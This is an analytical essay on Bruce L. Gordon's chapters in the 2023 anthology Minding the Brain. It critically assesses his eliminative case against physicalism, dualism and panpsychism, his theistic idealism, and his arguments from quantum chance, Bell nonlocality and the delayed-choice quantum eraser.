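# Bruce L. Gordon's Chapters in Minding the Brain (2023)

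## Gordon, the anthology and the theories of mind in dispute

Bruce L. Gordon, a philosopher of physics, wrote chapters 8 ("Mind over Matter: Idealism Ascendant") and 20 ("Consciousness and Quantum Information") of *Minding the Brain*, a 2023 anthology about how the mind relates to the brain. He is an idealist, which means he holds that minds and their experiences are fundamental and that matter depends on them. In his version, theistic idealism, God creates immaterial minds and gives them a shared, coordinated experience of a physical world, with no self-sufficient material stuff behind it.

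Few philosophers today are idealists. More hold physicalism, the view that everything real is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Gordon and his colleagues often call this view materialism. In *The Routledge Handbook of Idealism and Immaterialism*, a large academic survey to which Gordon also contributed, Farris and Göcke (2022) describe materialism as dominant in philosophical and scientific discussion, though they see interest in the alternatives returning.

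### The author and the publisher

Gordon trained in the philosophy of physics rather than the philosophy of mind. Houston Baptist University's *Bruce Gordon, PhD* lists a first degree in applied mathematics, master's degrees in philosophy and in theology, a piano diploma, and a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science from Northwestern University, specializing in physics. He wrote his dissertation with Arthur Fine, a philosopher who works on quantum theory, according to Academic Influence's *Bruce Gordon*. He is now a professor at Houston Baptist, since renamed Houston Christian University, where he has taught courses ranging from calculus and mathematical logic to intelligent design theory.

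Intelligent design is the claim that some features of living things and the universe come from an intelligent cause and not from undirected processes. Its main promoter is the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle that Bruce Chapman and George Gilder founded in 1990. The stated mission of the institute's Center for Science and Culture is to spread the view that people and the natural world were designed and did not come from "a blind and undirected process". Biologists overwhelmingly reject intelligent design, and in 2005 a US federal judge ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that it is not science and cannot be separated from its religious origins.

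Gordon has worked in this movement since the late 1990s. He helped run the Michael Polanyi Center, a short-lived intelligent design center at Baylor University, later served as research director of the Center for Science and Culture, and remains a senior fellow of the institute. He wrote an essay on whether intelligent design counts as science for the collection *Signs of Intelligence*. The Henry Center's *Bruce L. Gordon* lists two other volumes he co-edited, *The Nature of Nature* (2011) and *Biological Information* (2013).

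Idealism does not depend on any of this. David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind with no part in the movement, has a chapter on idealism in the same Routledge handbook as Gordon. The affiliation still matters because the institute's press published the anthology, and its news site and podcast, Mind Matters, carries much of the public discussion of Gordon's chapters. The host usually agrees with him already, so these discussions are a poor way to find weaknesses in his arguments.

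### The book and Gordon's place in it

Menuge, Krouse and Marks (2023) edited the anthology *Minding the Brain: Models of the Mind, Information, and Empirical Science*. Angus Menuge is a philosopher, and Robert J. Marks is a Baylor professor who directs the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, which produces Mind Matters. Before publication, Mind Matters promoted the book under a different title beginning *Mind and Matter: Modern Dualism, Idealism*.

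The printed volume has 490 pages. The anthology has 25 chapters in four units, and three of the chapters are online only. The first unit introduces the subject and sets out the case against physicalism. The second covers the philosophy of mind, the third neuroscience and psychology, and the fourth information, computation and quantum theory. Philosophers wrote most of the first half and scientists most of the second. Gordon is one of the few contributors with a chapter in each half, chapter 8 in the second unit and chapter 20 in the fourth.

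Neither the editors' *An Introduction to Minding the Brain*, published by Mind Matters, nor Salvo's review, *More Than Matter*, identifies the three online chapters, so it is unclear whether any of them is Gordon's.

In the introduction the editors describe their aim as "to aggregate and showcase a broad spectrum of non-materialist perspectives". They add that neither they nor the publisher endorse every part of every chapter, and that the contributors disagree with one another. But the editors chose to develop several forms of dualism and idealism, and they report that all the contributors find evidence that the mind is more than the brain. The book is a real debate about what should replace physicalism, but the contributors' agreement that physicalism fails results from how the editors picked them, so it is not a reason to think that physicalism fails. The chapters did receive some outside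 checking. According to the Salvo reviewer, herself an editor at the press, contributors respond to comments from expert reviewers who read the chapters before publication.

In chapter 8 Gordon examines the main theories of mind and asks which one remains tenable. In chapter 20 he asks how consciousness relates to quantum information, a question of particular interest to idealists. In a conversation about the book that Mind Matters (2023) recorded, one speaker explained to Marks that quantum theory blurs the ordinary notion of a material object, and that idealists use this to suggest that physical events are fundamentally transfers of information between minds. The speaker did not accept the idea but wanted it to get a fair hearing, which is close to the editors' stated policy for the volume.

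### The theories of mind

When someone touches a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin fire, a signal travels up the arm and spinal cord, cells in several regions of the brain become active, and it hurts. A scientist with good enough instruments could record every step in the nervous system without feeling the pain. The mind-body problem is the question of whether the felt pain and the nerve activity are one thing or two, and if two, whether either produces the other.

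In the same accident, the person also thinks, "That stove is on", and the thought is about the stove. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. A brain cell has a size, a voltage and a chemical makeup, but it is not obvious what would make it about a stove.

Physicalists give three main accounts of the burned hand. Eliminative physicalists hold that our everyday talk of beliefs and feelings is a mistaken theory, and that a finished science of the brain would describe what happened without it. They usually target belief, and fewer of them deny that pain exists. Reductive physicalists hold that the pain is real and is identical to the nerve activity, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Non-reductive physicalists hold that the pain depends wholly on physical states, so that it could not differ unless something physical differed, but that it is not identical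 to any one kind of physical state. They often point out that an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system.

Dualists think that this leaves something out. Property dualists accept that the only kind of substance is physical, but hold that the brain has mental properties, such as the painfulness of the burn, that cannot be reduced to its physical ones. This view is close to non-reductive physicalism. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by asking whether a complete physical duplicate of the burned person would have to be in pain. Non-reductive physicalists think it would, while property dualists think the physical facts alone do not guarantee pain, even if the actual laws of nature ensure that pain always accompanies them.

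Substance dualists go further and hold that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. In their view, the burn damages the body, the body affects the immaterial mind, and the mind feels the pain. René Descartes gave the classic modern version.

Hylomorphism, which comes from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, is the view that the soul is the form of the living body, roughly the organization that makes its matter a living human being. On this view, pain belongs to the whole living person, not to a brain or a separate mind. Gordon reads Aristotle as holding that the form cannot exist without the matter. Aquinas held that the human soul can survive death, though in a diminished condition until it regains a body. Gordon classes hylomorphism as a kind of dualism. Some of its defenders would object, since they hold that a human being is one thing, with form and matter as its principles.

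Panpsychism is the view that mentality is a basic feature of the physical world. Some panpsychists place it in the smallest parts of matter and say that a pain somehow arises from very simple mental features of the particles in the brain. Others start with the universe as a whole and treat individual minds as aspects of it.

Idealists reverse the physicalist's order by treating the pain as fundamental and the hand, the stove and the nerve cells as patterns in what minds experience or could experience. This does not make the stove imaginary. Menuge said in a Mind Matters (2023) interview that ordinary things like tables and chairs become bundles of ideas, and that one can rebuild a common-sense picture of the world on that basis without any matter that exists independently of minds. In Gordon's theistic version, God keeps the bundles stable and consistent from one person to the next, so a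 doctor who examines the burn sees the same hand that the patient feels.

Gordon argues for idealism by eliminating its rivals, so it matters a good deal how he defines them. He defines two of them more narrowly than their defenders would. In Mind Matters' *Beyond Materialism*, a long interview about chapter 8, he describes non-reductive physicalism as the view that no law connects mental properties with the physical properties they depend on. That was Donald Davidson's position, but many non-reductive physicalists think there are such laws. He also describes the mental properties of property dualism as having no effect on the body, so that pain, for example, would play no part in making someone pull a hand away. Many property dualists accept this conclusion, called epiphenomenalism, but others reject it. An objection that works only against the narrower version of a theory does not rule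 out the wider one.

### Where Gordon has made the argument

Gordon had made parts of this case for more than a decade before the anthology came out. *The Nature of Nature* includes his essay "A Quantum-Theoretic Argument against Naturalism", naturalism being the view that the natural world is all there is. On the Mind Matters podcast (2021), he and its host Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who also contributed to the anthology, discussed whether matter dissolves into mathematics at the smallest scale. They returned to idealism, quantum mechanics and neuroscientific findings in Mind Matters' *Neuroscience, Quantum Physics, and the Nature of Reality* (2022).

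The most substantial precursor is Gordon's chapter in the Routledge handbook, "Idealism and Science: The Quantum-Theoretic and Neuroscientific Foundations of Reality". It came out a year before the anthology and is forty pages long (pages 536 to 575), according to the catalogue entry for *Idealism and science* (2022). It sits between a chapter on quantum cosmology by Stephen Meyer, who directs the Center for Science and Culture, and one by Stathis Psillos, a philosopher of science from outside that circle. Other contributors to both books include J. P. Moreland, Charles Taliaferro and Joshua Farris, who co-edited the handbook. The handbook, however, comes from a mainstream academic publisher and has a much wider range of contributors.

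Outside the anthology, the closest guide to chapter 8 is the *Beyond Materialism* interview. Egnor opens it by naming the chapter as the subject, and Gordon then works through the theories of mind in roughly the order given above. The interview first ran as a series of episodes; the second part, Mind Matters' *Mind Over Matter* (2024), is dated 16 May 2024, about eight months after the book appeared. The interview is good evidence of what Gordon thinks and how he orders his case, but weaker evidence of what he wrote in the chapter, because he is speaking and calls one of his answers "off-the-cuff". He names panpsychism as one of the two options that remain once dualism is set aside and mentions its "inadequacies", but he never says what they are, so the interview lacks that step of the elimination.

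The transcript also contains errors, so its exact wording is not very reliable. It names the idealist Bernardo Kastrup as "Bernardo Castro", and it has "Hegerfeldt annulment" in place of a reference to the physicist Gerhard Hegerfeldt and the philosopher David Malament, who each proved results about whether quantum particles can have a location.

Mind Matters' *Mind Before Matter* (2025), the publisher's short written summary of the conversation, is further removed from the chapter. It is a useful overview, but some of Gordon's claims are firmer in it than in the conversation. He told Egnor that mental states on the non-reductive view "seem to be merely epiphenomenal in a lot of ways"; in the summary, they simply have no independent causal role. It also omits panpsychism.

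The closest sources for chapter 20 are less directly related. The last part of the interview deals with quantum mechanics, but as a continuation of the discussion of chapter 8. The Routledge chapter, written for academic readers, covers quantum theory at length. Gordon's essay *Quantum physics and the end of naturalism*, written for the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British publisher of popular philosophy, sets out his view that quantum experiments rule out a self-contained natural world. All three show what Gordon believes about quantum physics, but they are not a substitute for the chapter's own treatment of quantum information.

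## The philosophical case against physicalism and for idealism

Gordon does not number the steps of his elimination in the Mind Matters interview about chapter 8, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. People have minds. They have experiences, and their thoughts are about things.
2. The right account of the mind is some form of physicalism, dualism, panpsychism or idealism.
3. No form of physicalism accounts for experience and intentionality, and a purely physical world could not explain its own existence.
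4. Property dualism, hylomorphism and substance dualism all have serious defects.
5. Both forms of panpsychism have serious defects.
6. So some form of idealism is the best account left.
7. Idealism without God leaves the existence of a world to experience unexplained.
8. So theistic idealism is the best account.

The word "defects" matches Gordon's treatment of dualism. He speaks of its "puzzlements" and told Egnor that he would not try very hard to change a dualist's mind. A theory with defects can still be the best one available, so Gordon has to show that idealism has fewer problems than its rivals, which is harder than finding problems in each of them.

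### Physicalism

The familiar complaint against eliminative physicalists is that they believe there are no beliefs. Gordon concedes that this may be a little unfair, because an eliminativist will answer that the complaint assumes what is in dispute. He offers a better version. Eliminativists want to say that our everyday theory of the mind is false, but Gordon asks what could be false if there are no beliefs. He thinks they would need a new theory of meaning that does not rely on truth, and he doubts that they can produce one.

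Eliminativists could answer that sentences are true or false, and that sentences are only sounds or marks. They would still need to explain how marks can mean anything without thoughts behind them. Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, compared the incoherence charge to an argument that nobody can deny the existence of a "vital spirit", since anyone without one would be dead. The comparison answers the charge of outright contradiction, but it does not explain how marks get their meaning. Most physicalists are not eliminativists, so the case against physicalism depends much more on what Gordon says about reduction.

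Gordon charges reductive physicalists with a category mistake, the error of giving something a property that things of its kind cannot have, as in calling the number seven green. He holds that a physical state is "intrinsically incapable" of being conscious or of being about anything. But reductive physicalists deny this. Someone who thinks that pain is a brain state already believes that some physical states hurt, and calling that belief a category mistake gives them no new reason to reconsider it.

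The charge is persuasive because pain and nerve activity seem so different. This is Gordon's strongest point, but physicalists do have an answer. Many explain the seeming difference through phenomenal concepts, the concepts of experiences that people get by having them. A person learns what pain is by being in pain and learns about nerve cells from a textbook. On this account, the two concepts refer to one state in such different ways that the claim that pain is nerve activity will always look doubtful, even if it is true. David Chalmers has replied with a dilemma about whether a creature physically identical to us but without experience could lack these concepts. If it could, physics does not explain the concepts. If it could not, the concepts do not explain how our situation differs from the creature's. Philosophers still disagree about whether his reply succeeds.

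His argument about intentionality is weaker. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, describe how non-mental things such as ink on a page or patterns of electricity in a wire can carry content. Gordon could reply that ink gets its meaning from readers, but tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. Functional accounts of intentionality build on cases of this kind. Roughly, a state in a frog's brain is about flies because natural selection gave it the function of responding to flies and guiding the tongue. This also allows for error, since the frog can snap at a pellet. It is less clear whether the state is about flies or about small dark moving things, and less clear still how to extend the account to thoughts about square roots. These gaps are real, but they look like unfinished work rather than a category mistake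 such as calling a number green.

### Mental properties that do nothing

Gordon makes much the same objection to non-reductive physicalism and property dualism. If the brain alone moves the body, then beliefs have no effect on what anyone does. And if no law ties beliefs to brain states, beliefs could fail to match the world without anyone noticing. We would then have no reason to think any belief true, including belief in non-reductive physicalism or property dualism.

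The argument needs both conditions. Suppose that mental states have no effects but that a law of nature ties each one to a particular brain state. Brains that track predators and food help animals survive, so the beliefs that go with those brain states could be mostly true even though the beliefs themselves have no effects. Chalmers and many other property dualists accept such laws. Their view still implies, awkwardly, that pain does not cause people to say "that hurts".

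Non-reductive physicalists usually hold that mental properties have effects. Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to cause the peck, but it would be odd to call its redness irrelevant, since scarlet is one way of being red. If a brain state is one way of having a belief, the belief can likewise be relevant to what the brain state causes. But nobody needs a theory to see why scarlet things are red, while the link between brain states and beliefs is in question.

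### Souls and the two-thinkers problem

Gordon regards the remaining forms of dualism as much better. His main philosophical objection to them is that if a soul can think, and a living human being made up of soul and body can think too, then two things seem to be thinking whenever someone has a thought. He directs this objection at Thomistic hylomorphism and at composite dualism, the view that a person is a soul and a body joined together.

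One reply is that the person thinks by having a part that thinks, much as a person touches a table by having a hand that touches it, and that there is only one act of thinking, just as there is only one act of touching. Thomists can add, as Aquinas did, that in this life the human being thinks by means of the soul, and the soul itself is not really a thinker. But if the soul goes on thinking alone after death, it seems to be a thinker in its own right, and Gordon suspects that this makes Aquinas a substance dualist. In the earlier Mind Matters interview, he called the usual Thomist explanation "tap dancing".

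None of this applies to a simpler substance dualism, in which the person is the soul and uses the body, so there is only one thinker. The usual objection to this view is that an immaterial mind and a physical body have no common medium through which to interact. A related puzzle, as Menuge and colleagues explain, is why a given mind moves one body and not another. Gordon does not press either point in the interview. He instead adds the quantum evidence against dualism, so his rejection of simple substance dualism depends heavily on physics.

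Gordon also could not easily use the pairing puzzle against dualism. He explains why one mind feels what happens to one particular hand by saying that God arranges it so, and a dualist who believes in God can give the same answer.

### Panpsychism and what the list leaves out

Gordon's objection to bottom-up panpsychism appears in Mind Matters' *A Physicist and Philosopher Examines Panpsychism* (2021). If electrons have tiny experiences, panpsychists must explain how billions of these add up to one person's experience of a sunset. In William James's classic illustration, twelve people each think hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence, but there is no thought of the whole sentence anywhere in the group. Panpsychists call this the combination problem and take it seriously.

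Gordon describes cosmopsychism, the top-down form, in that conversation but gives no argument against it. Other philosophers have argued that if the universe is a single conscious subject, it is hard to see how it could contain separate people who do not know one another's thoughts. It would have to feel one person's certainty and another's doubt about the same question at once.

Some people who share Gordon's dissatisfaction with physicalism adopt panpsychism rather than idealism. In *The Varieties of Physicalist Ontology*, Segall (2020) rejects eliminativism, epiphenomenalism and emergentism in favor of panpsychism. Segall prefers Alfred North Whitehead's version, which starts from processes and relations rather than particles with mental properties, and argues that it avoids many of the difficulties of the usual version.

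Gordon's list is also incomplete. It omits neutral monism, the view that mind and matter are both forms of something that is neither, and William Hasker's emergent dualism, in which a sufficiently complex brain produces a new mental substance. Colin McGinn's position is harder to classify. He thinks the link between brain and mind is natural, but that human beings may not be clever enough to understand it. If McGinn is right, we should expect physicalist theories to have failed so far, and their failure is little evidence against physicalism.

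### The principle of sufficient reason

Gordon has another argument against physicalism, which doesn't concern the mind and starts from the principle of sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* gives a simple form of the principle, that for every fact there must be a sufficient reason why it is the case. Anyone who accepts this without restriction rejects brute facts, which are facts with no explanation.

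In the chapter 8 interview, Gordon argues that whatever might not have existed needs an explanation, and that this includes the physical universe, which did not have to exist and could have had different properties. He says another physical thing cannot provide the explanation, because that thing would need explaining too. He concludes that the explanation has to end in something that exists necessarily and is not physical. In a short review for the Henry Center, Gordon applies similar reasoning to the laws of nature, arguing that naturalists have no sustainable account of what makes physical events follow laws.

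An obvious objection is that the universe may be a brute fact. Bertrand Russell took this position in a 1948 radio debate with the Jesuit philosopher Frederick Copleston. Gordon answers that if the whole universe can exist for no reason, so can anything in it, and we could never tell which things have explanations. He told Egnor that this "makes science pointless".

That last claim is too strong. Post (1991), in *Metaphysics*, points out that people can look for gold without assuming there is gold wherever they look. Similarly, scientists can look for causes without assuming that everything has one.

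Koons and Pruss (2020), in *Skepticism and the principle of sufficient reason*, give a more careful version of Gordon's worry. If the light reaching your eyes as you look at a computer screen had popped into existence without a cause, and only happened to match what was on the screen, you would not really be seeing the screen. Past experience can't show that this is far-fetched, because your memories might have popped into existence as well. Koons and Pruss conclude that we can know that we have knowledge of the outside world only if we can know, without relying on experience, that natural facts have explanations.

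A physicalist can resist in two ways. The first is to say that the universe as a whole is a special case, because nothing came before it or lies outside it, and that allowing one brute fact there does not mean light could appear in the living room without a cause. Koons and Pruss respond that all natural facts are alike in the relevant way, and much of the dispute depends on whether that is true. The second is to accept that we may know things about the world without being able to prove to ourselves that we know them, which many philosophers already believe for other reasons.

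Peter van Inwagen raised a well-known objection to the principle of sufficient reason. He considers C, the collection of all truths that might have been false. C itself might have been false, so by the principle something must explain it. If the explanation might also have been false, it belongs to C and would have to explain itself. If the explanation is a necessary truth, and a sufficient reason guarantees what it explains, then C had to be true as well, and nothing could have been otherwise. That would contradict Gordon's starting point, that the universe might not have existed. It would also rule out free will as he understands it, because he holds that a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise.

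Koons and Pruss avoid this by weakening the principle so that it applies only to particular facts about the natural world, which a supernatural fact can explain. Gordon does not take up the objection in the interview, but he could adopt their version, or say that God's reasons explain the choice to create without making it inevitable. But then there may be no further explanation of why God made this world rather than an equally good one. A physicalist can fairly ask why explanation may stop there but not at the universe.

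The argument also doesn't decide between idealism and dualism. Koons and Pruss define a supernatural being as one with a part that is unbounded and infinite, and it takes more argument to show that such a being has a mind. A theist who believes in real, independent matter can accept every step. If the argument works, it counts against physicalism and godless forms of idealism such as Bernardo Kastrup's, but it doesn't rule out that God created matter.

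### What Gordon puts in their place

Gordon takes his positive view mainly from George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish bishop and philosopher. In Mind Matters' *Why Idealism Is Actually a Practical Philosophy*, he says that material substances do not exist and that what we call the physical world consists of ideas in the mind of God, who gives us our experience of it directly. This is a claim about what exists, whereas Immanuel Kant's idealism is about what we can know. Gordon notes that Kant's view is compatible with material things that we can never perceive as they are in themselves.

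Gordon holds that human beings are substances in their own right, not ideas in God's mind. He contrasts this with the view, which he ascribes to the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, that we too are only thoughts of God. The difference matters for Gordon's argument because a thought of God would not obviously be a thinker, and it is hard to see how it could make free choices. Salvo reports that William Dembski objects in the anthology that we are not just thoughts of God, but this objection applies to Edwards's view and not to Gordon's.

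When Egnor asked why God would bother with matter, Gordon answered that a finite mind has to experience things from somewhere. He said the material world gives each person a location in space and time, and a way to meet other people. Gordon is also willing to borrow from hylomorphism, treating form and matter as two aspects of experience.

The brain is part of what God presents to us. In his earlier interview with Mind Matters, Gordon said that the brain "constrains and channels" consciousness but does not produce it. He also agreed with Egnor that brain damage can shut down intellectual abilities.

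Idealism has an explanatory gap of its own here. Someone with frontotemporal dementia can lose tact, sympathy and judgment while still seeing and hearing normally. If the mind is an immaterial substance and the brain is one of the things it experiences, it would be unsurprising for a change in the brain to alter the perceptions God gives the mind, but it is more surprising that such a change alters the mind's own character. Gordon can say that God coordinates minds and brains so that finite creatures can live in an orderly world, but he could say this whatever neurologists had found. The same explanation would fit if damage to the liver, rather than the brain, destroyed people's judgment. Physicalists expect minds to depend on some organ that processes information, and neurologists have found a great many specific dependencies. Physicalists cannot yet say why any of this processing feels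 like something. Idealists avoid that problem by starting with experience, but they have little to say about why experience depends on the brain in the particular ways it does.

Gordon and Egnor see some support for an immaterial mind in the work of Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who electrically stimulated the brains of awake patients. Penfield could produce movements, sensations and memories, but never abstract reasoning, and seizures do not seem to make anyone do calculus. Physicalists can reply that reasoning needs many brain areas working in sequence, so stimulation is more likely to disrupt it than to start it. Stimulation may also affect the will. In a 2009 study by Michel Desmurget and colleagues, patients whose parietal cortex was stimulated during surgery reported a strong desire to move.

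### Near-death experiences

Gordon uses reports of near-death experiences mainly against hylomorphism. He thinks the diminished soul Aquinas described would have no sensory experience. But people who come close to death often report experiences more vivid than ordinary life, and some blind people report seeing. Egnor answered that Aquinas allowed angels to perceive without bodies, and that a separated soul might perceive in a similar way. Menuge, too, calls the reports a challenge to hylomorphism rather than a refutation.

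It matters a great deal whether people have perceived things while their brains were not working. According to Mind Matters, Gary Habermas, who wrote the anthology's chapter on the subject, counts more than 110 cases in which others later corroborated what the person described. Such collections are hard to assess because they leave out people who described things that did not happen. The timing is often uncertain too. Egnor's example is Pam Reynolds, whose surgeons stopped her heart and drained the blood from her brain to repair an aneurysm. The events she described most accurately, such as the use of a bone saw and a remark about her small blood vessels, happened while she was under anesthetic but before her heart stopped.

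Sam Parnia and colleagues designed two hospital studies that could do better. In the first, AWARE (2014), they put pictures on high shelves, where only someone looking down from the ceiling could see them. The study covered 2,060 cardiac arrests at 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria. They interviewed 140 survivors, and 101 completed a second, more detailed interview. Of those 101, nine had near-death experiences, and two remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. The researchers could check one of these two accounts against the record, and it was accurate for perhaps three minutes after the heart stopped. But 78 percent of the arrests, including those of both patients with visual memories, happened in rooms with no shelf, so the researchers couldn't use the pictures to test what the two patients saw.

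In AWARE II (2023), researchers brought a tablet and headphones to patients during resuscitation. The tablet displayed images, and the headphones repeated the names of three fruits. Of 567 patients at 25 hospitals, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Eleven of them reported memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness, and six of those described a transcendent experience of death. Nobody identified the images, and one person identified the fruits. The researchers also recorded brain waves, and in some patients they found activity that normally accompanies consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. The brain can therefore be active after the heart stops, while doctors are pumping blood through the brain.

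The two studies are the best attempts so far to detect perception outside the body under controlled conditions, and neither detected it, though they had too few survivors to rule it out. A confirmed case would seriously challenge physicalism, but it would support substance dualism at least as much as idealism. Egnor told Gordon that near-death experiences are powerful evidence for a more robust substance dualism.

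### Integrated information theory

Gordon partly likes integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information that only a physically integrated system can have. Phi measures this information. Very roughly, phi is high when the parts of a system affect one another so much that cutting the system in two would destroy much of its causal structure.

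Gordon thinks Tononi is wrong to equate a system's causal properties with experience, but he considers the research valuable for finding out which physical processes go with which experiences. He calls Tononi a materialist. That label is debatable, because Tononi's theory implies that even some very simple systems are slightly conscious, and many people regard it as a form of panpsychism.

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They complained that the media had presented it as well tested when experiments had examined only side predictions, not its core claims. Gordon mentioned the letter to Egnor as an example of pressure to conform. But the signatories' stated objection was about testability, and other scientists who doubt the theory publicly criticized the pseudoscience label.

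The test behind much of that publicity appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of integrated information theory and of its rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Both sides committed to predictions in advance. The team then showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols to 256 people while recording their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography and, in some epilepsy patients, implanted electrodes. Supporters of integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last about as long as the image did, but the sustained synchronization they also predicted there did not appear. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory had expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the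 image vanished, but the team mostly failed to find one.

The experimenters did not measure phi, which nobody can calculate for a whole human brain. If phi is only a correlate of consciousness, as Gordon reads it, someone still has to show that the two are correlated, and the Cogitate results cannot do that. The results do provide evidence about where and when brain activity tracks what a person sees, which physicalists, dualists and idealists can all accept.

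## The case from quantum physics and quantum information

Substance dualists need real matter for the soul to interact with, and Gordon thinks quantum physics has shown that there isn't any. He has also argued for this outside the anthology. *A Quantum-Theoretic Argument Against Naturalism* gives the technical version, and *Does quantum mechanics beckon the end of naturalism?* (2024) gives a short popular one, which is the Institute of Art and Ideas essay under another title. The argument below comes from these two works and his interviews. Chapter 20 was published between the two works and may present parts of the argument differently.

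In the technical version, Gordon says that naturalists can explain things only by material objects, causes, events and processes. He then argues that two features of quantum physics need an explanation but have none of this kind. He concludes that naturalism is false.

### Chance

Physicists describe a quantum system with a wave function, a mathematical object that gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. A measurement is, roughly, any interaction that leaves a definite result, such as a click in a detector. For example, when a photon reaches a half-silvered mirror, its wave function gives it a 50 percent chance of passing through and a 50 percent chance of bouncing off. Two photons with the same wave function can do different things, and standard quantum theory contains nothing else that explains the difference.

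In the chapter 8 interview with Mind Matters, Gordon contrasts quantum outcomes with a coin toss. Someone who knew the exact force of the flip and the state of the air could predict how the coin would land, so the odds only reflect our ignorance. He thinks no extra information would let us predict a quantum outcome, and he infers that the outcome has no sufficient physical reason.

Some physicists dispute this, as the discussion of Bohmian mechanics below explains, but we can grant it for the sake of argument. In the 2024 essay, Gordon extends his case against brute facts to quantum chance and adds that nobody can assign a probability to something that has no explanation.

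But quantum events do have probabilities. Nobody can predict when a particular carbon-14 atom will decay, but about half the atoms in a sample will decay within 5,700 years. Someone can accept chance that follows a precise law without accepting that anything at all might happen for no reason. Gordon can fairly ask why the law holds, but that question arises just as much for Newton's laws, so quantum chance adds nothing to it.

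### Nonlocality

Two particles are entangled when one wave function describes the pair and cannot be split into a separate wave function for each. Gordon's example is a pair of electrons whose spins always come out opposite when two experimenters measure them along the same direction. That result alone could be explained in the same way as a pair of gloves placed in two boxes, where finding the left glove in one box tells you that the other holds the right one. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that the glove explanation fails when the experimenters also measure along different directions.

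Most experimenters use a version of Bell's result called the CHSH inequality, after the four physicists who published it in 1969. Each experimenter chooses between two directions and scores the result as +1 or −1. Suppose each pair leaves its source with all the answers already fixed: A and A′ for the first electron's two directions, B and B′ for the second's. Now consider this sum:

S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

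B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. S is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average lies between −2 and 2. Nobody can measure all four quantities on one pair, but experimenters can estimate each term from a different batch of pairs, provided their choices of direction are independent of the values the pairs carry.

For Gordon's electrons, quantum theory predicts that the average product of the two scores is minus the cosine of the angle between the directions. If one experimenter uses 0 and 90 degrees and the other uses 45 and −45, the first three terms are each about −0.71 and A′B′ is about +0.71. S is then about −2.83, as far outside the limits as quantum theory allows. Gordon works through a related inequality by Eugene Wigner, in which fixed answers would require 0.5 to be no larger than 0.292.

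When he wrote that chapter, no single experiment had ruled out both of the main loopholes, a hidden signal between the detectors and a biased sample of detected particles. A group at Delft did so in 2015 with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometers apart, measuring S = 2.42 ± 0.20 in 245 trials. In 2023 a group at ETH Zurich used superconducting circuits and measured S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033 in more than a million trials. Both results favored quantum theory, as Gordon had predicted.

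Gordon concludes that the correlations have no physical cause, because nothing that travels at or below the speed of light can connect the two measurements, and no shared cause in the past fixed the results. He compares the correlations to word-for-word identical exam essays from two students. A teacher would never accept that the match just happened, but the quantum correlations have no equivalent of copying or a common text to explain them.

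However, Bell's theorem rules out only local causes, and Gordon needs to rule out all physical causes. A physicalist can say that the entangled state is a physical thing that is spread over both places and explains the correlations. Physicists can produce entangled pairs with lasers and crystals, calculate how strongly the results will match, and spoil the match with heat. If students who came in through a particular door always wrote matching essays, we would suspect the door had something to do with it. The correlations also don't let anyone send a message faster than light.

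Gordon thinks that describing entangled things as a single whole only renames the puzzle. He also raises a problem from relativity. People moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so they can disagree about whether an entangled state has already collapsed, that is, gone from a range of possibilities to one result. He regards this as a contradiction. But he grants that a single true "now", which nobody could detect, would remove it, and he thinks there are independent reasons to believe in one. His case then depends on his separate argument that there are no particles.

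### The delayed-choice quantum eraser

Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues published the best-known eraser experiment in 2000. They sent laser light through two slits to a crystal that turned some of the photons into entangled pairs. One photon of each pair, the signal photon, went to a movable detector where interference stripes might appear. Its partner traveled a longer route to one of four other detectors. Two of these revealed which slit the pair came from. The other two combined the routes, which "erased" that information. The partner reached its detector about eight nanoseconds after the signal photon landed.

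According to Gordon, the interference already exists when someone chooses whether to look at the path, and looking destroys it. He concludes that measurement creates what we find and that, without measurement, there is no substantial material reality at the smallest scale.

But the signal photons as a whole never form stripes, whatever anyone does with their partners. The stripes appear only after the experimenters sort the signal photons by which detector their partners hit. Suppose 100 signal photons land at each of two spots. With the path erased, one erasing detector might detect the partners of 80 photons from the first spot and 20 from the second, while the other detects the partners of the remaining 20 and 80. Each group then shows a stripe, one at the first spot and the other at the second. With the path revealed, each path detector might detect the partners of 50 photons from each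 spot, so neither group shows a stripe. The total at each spot is 100 either way.

So the later choice doesn't change anything at the signal detector. It only affects how the experimenters can sort the record afterward. Gordon's inference depends on the choice switching a pattern on or off, which doesn't happen.

Gordon also points out that experimenters have made the choice too far away for any signal to reach the other photon in time. Xiao-Song Ma and colleagues did this in 2013, with one version of the experiment spanning 144 kilometers between two of the Canary Islands. Their results count against the idea that each photon sets out as either an ordinary wave or an ordinary particle. But few physicalists hold that idea, and Bell experiments are a stronger test of the views they do hold.

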